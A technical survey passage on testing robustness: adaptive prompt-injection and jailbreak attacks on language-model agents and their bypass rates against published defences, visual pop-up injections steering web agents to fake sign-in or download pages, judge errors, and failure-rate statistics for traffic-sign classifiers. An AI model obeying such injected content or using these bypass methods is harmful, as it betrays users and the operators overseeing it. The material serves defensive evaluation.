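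Automated search can produce very different results from a fixed test. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but a persistent search could break most scenarios. The scenarios differed from those in the fixed test, so the attacker's adaptation may not explain the whole difference in results.

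The October 2025 study *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences in this way. Its attacks all repeat a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them and using the best to write the next ones. The researchers ran the loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. For each defence, they picked the methods that seemed most likely to work.

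| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (search) |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradients) |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (search) |
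| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% (search) |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% (search) |
| A hidden check | MELON | 95% (search) |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case (reinforcement learning) |

MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of stored attacks. The search had a 76% success rate against MELON without information about how the defence worked, and 95% with it.

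Success rates also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence, and in 75% with no defence. The stored attacks had a 0% success rate every time, so a team that relied on them would have thought the model was immune. The study left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, because these attacks would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

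More than 500 people took part in the human tests, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Together, they broke all 29 scenarios that the search also attacked, while the search broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. But this compares a crowd with one run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search. The human advantage may come largely from having many people with different ideas.

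That advantage may be shrinking. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks carried over from a public human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and suggest that human testing may be close to saturation. However, these are stored attacks written against other models, so their failure is weak evidence of what the people who wrote them could do against the new models directly.

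The researchers' own attacker consists of teams of AI agents that share notes and see each other's best attempts. It still tricked models that had looked robust in the competition, and every target was easier to trick when the attacking agents were more capable. The researchers switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so the results apply only to the model itself. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least be tested against attacks devised by AI agents, which already outperform published ones.

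The three kinds of test are therefore useful at different times:

| Purpose | Test | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an update has made something worse | Fixed set of stored attacks | After every change |
| Find out how the deployed defence holds up | Automated search against the complete system, with a description of the defence | Before release, and after any change to the model or defence |
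| Find techniques that the search never tries | Human testers who know how the defence works | Before a major release |

Successful attacks from the last two belong in the fixed set afterwards.

### A benchmark of web-agent defences

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 attack pages for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, half for agents that see only screenshots and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. Each page shows a harmless-looking pop-up on a copy of a real website. The pop-up's button leads to a download or a fake sign-in or permission page, and the screenshot does not show the destination.

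For each page and defence, a language model rewrote the pop-up and adjusted the page's appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The researchers then tested the selected page three more times, recording separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action. The screenshot agent completed the harmful action, which they call compromise, in 91.87% of runs on average under ten defences, and the other agent did so in 91.99% under eleven.

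These averages say less about adaptation than they seem to. With no defence and no rewriting, the pages already compromised the two agents in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs, and most defences barely changed that. Adaptation made a large difference in only four of the 21 combinations of agent and defence:

| Defence and agent | Original pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, agent with page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
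| SnapGuard, screenshot agent | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, screenshot agent | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, screenshot agent | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard's good result on the original pages was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders pushed most pages below the check's threshold. On a fixed test, SnapGuard would have appeared to recognise attacks.

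The choice of attack class also mattered, as several of the same defences stopped nearly all attacks from an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the harmful request. The new pages also transferred to two other models without further changes, with average compromise rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. All three models are fairly small (8 to 30 billion parameters), so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial agents.

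### How many attempts to allow

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 200$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 attempts, each attempt's probability of success would have to be below about 1 in 3,900.

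Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better on later attempts, while 50 versions of one bad idea will probably all fail. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 200 attempts at each scenario break only 10% of the scenarios, while the formula gives 87%. Testers therefore have to run the attempts and plot the share of scenarios broken against the number of attempts allowed.

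Reflection's report is a good example because it gives both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If attempts were independent, breaking half the scenarios in 200 attempts would take a success rate of only 0.35% per attempt. That figure alone would make the model look almost unbreakable. In Gray Swan's tests, an attempt is one user turn, and several can belong to the same conversation, which is another reason not to apply a formula that assumes independence.

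Comparisons between attacks need equal budgets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared a rewriting attack that could collect up to 25 responses per request with a story-based attack that got one. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 when both attacks could collect at most five responses. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

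The right budget depends on the deployment. A company can limit how often one account retries, and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that limiting attempts helps stronger models considerably but weaker ones very little. Exposure to prompt injection also depends on how many agents read the planted message. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, about ten will obey.

### Errors by the judge

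An image test compares the prediction with a label. For free text, testers usually have another model, called a judge, decide whether an answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. For one target model, 31 of the 50 selected answers just translated the request back into English.

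Better judges also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models were right 81% to 94% of the time when they flagged an answer, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers.

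False alarms matter much more when an attack makes many attempts at each scenario. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear broken in 63% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each. The measured success rate is then no longer a lower bound on the model's weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged answers per scenario instead of stopping at the first. Having people check the flagged answers is safer still, because a search can also exploit flaws in the scorer. In the tests of StruQ, repeating a phrase many times raised the attacker's score without showing anything useful about the defence.

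A team should also publish how well its judge agrees with people. For its conversation tests, Reflection had three people label each of 600 answers, and its judge matched the majority 91.5% of the time. That is respectable, but the judge still disagreed with the majority on about one answer in twelve, which matters when two models' scores are only a few points apart.

Testers can often tell whether an attack on an agent succeeded without using a judge. Zhang and colleagues used page addresses, recorded actions and server logs. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker a harmless goal unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring booking. They then checked whether the agent called the tool for that goal with almost exactly the right values. Because the goal is harmless, the test can measure whether an agent obeys a stranger separately from whether it recognises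 danger, but the results do not measure how often an attacker could cause serious harm.

### Measuring useful work beside attack success

An agent that does nothing is immune to prompt injection. Testers therefore need to report how many ordinary tasks the system completes, both with and without an attack, beside the attack success rate. *APEX* (2026), which describes a defence that checks each action against the user's original request, reports all three for its own system and 13 rivals. Some low success rates look much less impressive next to the work completed without an attack:

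| System | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 100% (search) | 74% | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 71% (search) | 39% | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no defence | 17% (stored attacks) | 89% | *APEX* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Tool Filter | 0.2% (stored attacks) | 22% | *APEX* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, no defence | 4.6% (stored attack) | 22% | Reflection |

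Training a detector on the test attacks can hide the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained one on their own attack pages, and the compromise rate on those pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other agent, up from 1.1% for both. It was also tested on the same attacks it had trained on, so it still needs to be tested on held-out attacks.

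### When an attack adds no pressure

The APEX researchers tried an automated attack called AutoDojo on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks. Stored attacks had succeeded in only 17% of cases on the undefended agent, and AutoDojo did little better, so the researchers left this combination out of their robustness tests. Reporting that APEX withstood it would have looked like evidence of robustness, even though the attack posed little threat even to the undefended agent.

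The same attack was far stronger on another benchmark, where it raised the success rate against the undefended agent from 41% to 86%. An attack that tests one system well can therefore be a poor test of another. Before crediting a defence, testers should run the attack on the same system with the defence removed, much as they would plant a known adversarial example to test an attack on an image classifier.

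APEX kept attack success at 0% in every adaptive test its designers reported. However, those attacks could try at most ten candidates per case, and AutoDojo could try only four. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, successful searches needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The 0% is promising, but a search with several hundred queries per case would be a much stronger test.

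## From attack results to a deployment decision

The traffic-sign test battery produces a list of images, attacks and outcomes, but whoever approves the car for sale needs to know how often it will dangerously misread a sign. Estimating this from the list involves a confidence bound on the failure rate, and some judgement about how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it does.

### What zero failures on 1,000 images shows

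Suppose the battery causes no harmful error on any of the 1,000 test images. If these attacks would succeed on a share $p$ of all such signs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 images the bound is about 0.3%. To lower it to one in a million, the team would need about three million images without a failure. At 12,000 queries per image, the ℓ∞ ensemble alone would take 208 days on the team's processor.

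Each failure increases the number of tests needed. One failure in 1,000 images raises the bound to 0.47%, and supporting the one-in-a-million claim after one failure takes 4.7 million images. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies in simulation, gives figures for a much looser target. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, and 105 with two.

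The formula is valid only if the team fixed the number of images in advance. A team that sees a failure and keeps adding images until the bound looks acceptable can't use it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses intervals that stay valid whenever the sampling stops, though the bounds are somewhat wider.

Choosing between models causes a similar problem. A model that fails on 0.3% of signs has a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,000 images. If the team tests 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no errors. The team should therefore calculate the final bound from images that were not used to choose the model.

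The images also have to be independent draws from the signs the car will encounter. The car captures about 65 frames of each sign, so 1,000 frames may show only 15 different signs. In the worst case, they count as only 15 observations, and the bound rises to 18%. The bound is also loose for rare conditions. If fog accounts for 1% of driving, a random sample of 1,000 images contains about ten foggy ones, and ten successes leave a bound of 26% for fog. For ordinary programs, Ray and Thakkar address this problem by sampling separately inside the region where failures may go undetected. The sign team can do the same by collecting 1,000 foggy images and weighting the result by how common fog is.

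Testing more images doesn't make up for a weak attack. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that a failed attack means only that no adversarial example has been found yet, so the 0.3% is an upper limit on how often these particular attacks would succeed on more signs of the same kind. A better attack might succeed on all 1,000 images, and repeating the old attacks on another million would not reveal that.

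Certificates remove the dependence on the search, but they still need the sampling step. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) extends guarantees about single examples, under random disturbances, to a whole population. If $s$ of $m$ randomly drawn examples have certificates, then with probability at least $1-\psi$ the share of cases that the model handles correctly is at least

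$$(1-\phi)\left(\frac{s}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2m}}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the failure probability that each certificate allows. With 1,000 certificates out of 1,000, $\psi$ = 5% and $\phi$ = 1%, this guarantees 94.7%. The inequality behind it is loose when nearly everything passes, and the exact binomial bound would give 98.7%.

### The failure rates that safety standards demand

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The software company itemis lists the targets:

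| Level | Function rarely needed: failures per demand | Function needed often or constantly: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the car passes 20 stop or speed-limit signs an hour, and the engineers want fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. The car may then misread at most one sign in 20 million. To support a claim that the car meets this limit, the team would need to test it on 60 million signs without a failure, but they have only 1,000 signs.

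Even that allowance is too high, because other parts of the car can fail too. According to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, engineers add up the failure rates along a safety chain, and the total has to stay under the limit. If the classifier gets a quarter of the allowance, the number of signs rises to 240 million.

The comparison is rough. According to itemis, the numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, and software faults can't be meaningfully assessed that way, so IEC 61508 adds requirements for the development process. A relay wears out at an unpredictable time. If a neural network without internal randomness misreads an image, it will misread that image every time, so chance enters through which signs the car meets.

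A 2023 survey included in Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), compared the failure rates of image classifiers with safety targets. It combined many attacks and defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and every configuration fell far short of the targets. The limit for life-threatening errors was $10^{-9}$ failures per second, or 3.6 per million hours, which is no stricter than SIL 1. The models failed about $10^{-4}$ times per second on unaltered images. Under attack, the rate rose to about 0.1 per second for digits and 100 per second for CIFAR-10.

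Those rates are hard to interpret because the survey divided the number of errors by computing time, so a processor twice as fast would double the failure rate of an unchanged model. The rates under attack also assume that an attacker is active every second. The main finding holds despite both problems. The digit model's accuracy of 99.96% on ordinary images still means four errors in every 10,000, and a camera taking 30 frames a second captures 10,000 frames in under six minutes. The attack tests could not have shown compliance either, since each used 100 images and even a perfect score would have left an upper bound of 3% on the error rate.

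### Weighting each hazard by likelihood and cost

An attack battery also shows every sign at its worst, and most signs in service have no attacker. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, define a model's risk as the probability of damage times its cost. Damage occurs when an attack succeeds and nobody notices it in time. They estimate the probability by

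$$\hat P_{\text{damage}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \Psi\big(d(x)\big),$$

where $d(x)$ is the smallest successful change that any attack found for input $x$, and $\Psi$ is the chance that a change of that size goes unnoticed. Inputs that no attack broke count as zero. Suppose four images have distances of 1/255, 2/255, 6/255 and none, and the chances of going unnoticed are 90%, 80% and 30%. The estimate is then (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

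This avoids choosing a single ε, which can decide the ranking. Klemenc and Trittenbach compared four CIFAR-10 models on 200 images:

| Model | Attack success at 2/255 | Attack success at 8/255 | Estimated probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Adversarial training with less overfitting | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Robust training with extra unlabelled data | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

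The second and third models swap places between the two budgets. The third is ahead by 0.01 on the new measure, but that difference is far too small to rank them with only 200 images. The last model does best in all three columns, so using attack success at either budget would have led to the same choice.

The estimates are also weak because the researchers had no people to judge which changes were noticeable, so they derived $\Psi$ from the average sensitivity of the four models. Adding a fifth model would change every model's score. A product team can do better by also recording which changes people notice in the driver tests that set its budgets. If the size of a change largely determines whether people notice it, the team has to do this only once per application and can reuse the resulting curve for every new model.

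Klemenc and Trittenbach hold the cost of damage constant and leave out how likely an attack is. For a car with several hazards, both matter, and the total risk becomes

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_h \lambda_h\, q_h\, C_h,$$

where $\lambda_h$ is how often hazard $h$ occurs, $q_h$ is the chance that it leads to an error nobody corrects in time, and $C_h$ is the cost of that error. With invented figures for two candidate models:

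| Hazard | Occurrences per million signs | Cost | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B | Risk, A | Risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sticker on a stop sign | 2 | 100 | 40% | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Stop sign in fog | 5,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 500 | 1,500 |
| Limit read as too low in low sun | 20,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | | | | 660 | 1,560 |

Model A is four times as easy to fool with a sticker, but it carries less than half the risk because fog is much more common than hostile stickers. The choice would change only if hostile stickers appeared on more than 32 signs in a million. This threshold is more useful than the risk totals because nobody knows the true frequency of such attacks, but the team can judge whether 32 in a million is plausible.

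It may be, for model A. Attackers choose their targets, and a working design posted online could spread within days, so a low $\lambda$ for stickers partly assumes that nobody will publish one. The worst-case error rate applies to sticker attacks because someone designs them to fool the model. Fog density isn't chosen that way, so the fog rate in the table should come from randomly sampled foggy drives. Using the battery's worst-case fog result would overstate the risk.

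### Average results and the weakest inputs

An average can hide a group of inputs that fail far more often than the rest. If 25 of the 1,000 images fail, the overall failure rate is 2.5%, but if 20 of those 25 come from the 40 images of stop signs at dusk, the rate for that group is 50%. The team should break the results down by sign and lighting, then retest any group with a high failure rate on new images, because with enough groups, one will look bad by chance.

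Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, go looking for the weakest inputs on purpose. They plant "canaries", training images with deliberately false labels:

1. Train a reference model on CIFAR-10. For each training image, use a linear approximation to estimate how far an attack within 8/255 could lower the logit gap.
2. Take the 500 images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, and replace each true label with the reference model's runner-up class.
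3. Train a new model on this dataset with PGD training.
4. Find the canaries that the new model assigns to the false class, and use 20 steps of PGD to push them back to the true one.

The model learned the false label for 337 of the 500 canaries (67.4%), and PGD flipped 91.1% of those back. An ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.8% of the test images that the same model had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation largely misses the failures their audit exposes.

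But the two percentages measure different events. The ordinary attack turns right answers into wrong ones, while the audit's attack does the reverse, on training images picked for being vulnerable. The 91.1% also leaves out the canaries whose false label the model never learned. Counting all 500 canaries, the figure is 61%.

To test how much the relabelling contributes, the researchers matched each canary with another training image of the same class and similar estimated vulnerability, and left that image's label unchanged. They also tried choosing the images and the false labels at random.

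| Images (500 in each group) | Model predicts the runner-up or false class | Of those, flipped to the true class | Flipped, as a share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61% |
| Matched images with true labels | 23.8% | 99.2% | 24% |
| Random images with random false labels | 3.0% | 80.0% | 2% |

Relabelling nearly tripled the number of misread images but did not make them easier to flip. Misread images with true labels flipped back slightly more often than relabelled ones, and with smaller changes (2.82/255 on average versus 3.87/255). Careful selection doesn't seem to explain the high rate either, although the 80% in the last row rests on only 15 images. A simpler explanation is that a model that misreads one cat has still learned from thousands of others, so a small change is usually enough to reach the right answer.

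Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When the training set contained ten copies of each canary instead of one, the share of false labels the model learned rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, and the share that PGD could flip back fell from 65.6% to 35.9%.

The control test did not measure how often an attack succeeds on equally vulnerable images that the model reads correctly. That rate would be a better guide to attack success in service, where 91.1% should not be expected.

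The audit's comparison of defences has a similar problem, because the ranking depends on whether the flip rate is calculated over learned canaries or all canaries. Among learned canaries, the rate was 91.1% for PGD training, 88.6% for a variant called MART and 64.3% for TRADES, so TRADES appears by far the strongest. Among all canaries, the rate was 61% for PGD training, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES, which puts PGD training slightly ahead. The ranking changes because the TRADES model had learned 98% of the false labels, a larger share than in the other two models.

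The results for randomised smoothing are easier to use. The average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, and no attack flipped a canary inside its certified radius. An average over all inputs would have hidden how small the guarantees were for some of them. A team can get much of this information without canaries by reporting the smallest 1% or 5% of the distances from a minimum-norm attack. The canary audit also needs at least one extra training run, about 80 minutes here, and tests a model that no team would deploy.

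### Two channels can share a weakness

Engineers often make unreliable parts safer by using two of them. If two sign classifiers each fail on 1% of signs and the failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01%. If one attack always fools both, they fail together on 1%, and the second classifier adds nothing. In general,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is each channel's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint rate to 0.109%, eleven times the independent figure.

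*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness by counting how many different attacks it takes to break a pool of models. The method searches for one altered input that fools as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats with the rest. For a pool of eight models, the count ranges from one, if a single input fools them all, to eight, if every model needs its own attack.

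In one experiment, a pool of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers with varied architectures, training data and training methods took substantially more attacks to break than a pool of 20 that differed only in random seed. Further training the varied pool on labels from a single teacher network reduced the number of attacks needed to break it. The success rate against individual models hardly changed, so testing each model separately would have missed the pool's increased vulnerability.

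Language models showed the same pattern. Breaking all eight models in one pool took an average of 5.41 attacks per harmful request. That average fell to 4.07 after the models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.82 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a pool of six models, it fell from 3.26 to 3.07 and then to 1.73. These counts are upper bounds, because a better search might need fewer attacks. In a third pool of ten small models, individual robustness also fell by 5.3%, so shared weakness may not explain the whole change.

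None of this gives a joint failure rate for two channels, so the sign team has to measure its own. The attack should target both classifiers at once, because an attacker who knows about the second one will try to fool it too. The team should count a failure when the car as a whole acts on a wrong reading. Showing a joint rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 images without a joint failure, so 1,000 images without one can't support a claim that the classifiers fail independently.

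A second classifier trained on the same photographs, or on labels from the first, is the least promising choice. A map of known speed limits is better because stickers can't alter it, although it will be wrong at new roadworks. The car also needs a rule for disagreements. Two independent channels that each fail on 1% of signs will disagree on about 2% of them, and slowing down sharply every time would be hazardous.

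### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to tell from the report exactly which system the team attacked and repeat the test. At a minimum, it needs:

- the version of the model, its preprocessing, and the voting rule;
- the threat table, with the reason for each budget and the attacks the team left out;
- how the team chose the test images, how many there were, and whether they had influenced earlier decisions;
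- the code version, settings, random seeds and query limit of every attack, with evidence that each one works, such as its score on planted examples or on an undefended model;
- accuracy without an attack, the worst result for each image, and the robustness curve, all with confidence intervals;
- results for each hazard and for the weakest groups of images;
- the altered images themselves, and any runs that crashed or that the team stopped early.

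Researchers omit confidence intervals more often than any other item. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, looked at 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness and found that none gave a confidence interval.

The main claim should include its limits, as in this example: "We drew 1,000 stop and speed-limit signs at random from the 2026 road survey. For 31 of them, at least one of our attacks, within the limits in the threat table, caused a harmful error. With 95% confidence, the same attacks would cause harmful errors on at most 4.2% of signs drawn in the same way." Shortening this to "97% robust" leaves out the attacks, their limits and the uncertainty.

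### When testing cannot reach the target

The SIL 2 example allowed one misread sign in 20 million, while a test of 1,000 images with no errors supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate. If the team treats every sign as attacked, a separate safeguard can miss at most one in 60,000 of the classifier's errors. That would put the safeguard in the SIL 4 band for functions that act on demand. If the test covered 60,000 images with no errors, the safeguard could miss one error in 1,000, which is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Both calculations assume that the safeguard fails independently of the classifier.

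Certificates can fill part of the gap where they match the threat. Smoothing certificates might cover small differences between cameras, but an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 does not cover a sticker that changes a tenth of the sign. For hazards like that, a conventional safeguard outside the network is usually better. A rule could keep the car from exceeding the mapped speed limit by more than 10 km/h, whatever the sign appears to show, or cap how hard it brakes in response to a sign alone.

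ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers this use of non-AI functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The British standards body BSI describes a planned successor, the TS 22440 series, which also covers how security threats affect safety. The series is not finished. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, on examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

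If neither certificates nor safeguards close the gap, the team can limit when the car relies on the classifier, for instance by handing control to the driver in thicker fog. Otherwise, the team shouldn't release the system.

### Which changes require a new test

Retraining always does, because a new random seed can be enough to change robustness, as in the TRADES runs. Certificates can also vary with the seed. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits that differed only in random seed, then tried to prove that 100 test images were safe from any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.007. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images proven safe averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On photographs of Martian frost, the standard deviation of that share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget.

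These networks had ordinary training, and the digit result comes from a budget at which certified robustness was falling steeply, so the spread is probably unusually large. Jung and Szyller's three PGD-trained models, which also differed only in seed, all had robust accuracy between 51.0% and 51.3%. But a team can't know how much its own models vary between seeds without testing them. Choosing the best-scoring seed doesn't solve the problem, because on the frost images a model's score on one half of the test set predicted its score on the other half only weakly, with a correlation as low as 0.31.

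| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New weights, including retraining or compressing the model for a smaller chip | The whole battery |
| New camera, image crop or compression setting | The budgets in the threat table, then the whole battery with a new adaptive attack |
| New voting rule, second channel or safeguard | Stickers and joint attacks on the complete system |
| New country, sign or weather limit | The list of harmful errors, then the affected hazards on new images |
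| New attack, or a bug in the old attack code | That attack on the current model, followed by a new worst result for each image |
| Misread sign in service | The same scene and close variations, then the hazard's estimated frequency |

Klemenc and Trittenbach point out that directly simulating an attacker has to be redone after every change to the model or attack, which takes a lot of computation when a team updates often. The team can shorten the process by first replaying the altered images saved from the previous test, which takes minutes. If these images fool the new model more often than the old one, the team can reject the update without further tests. If they no longer work, the team still has to run the full set of tests, because the images were designed to fool the old weights.
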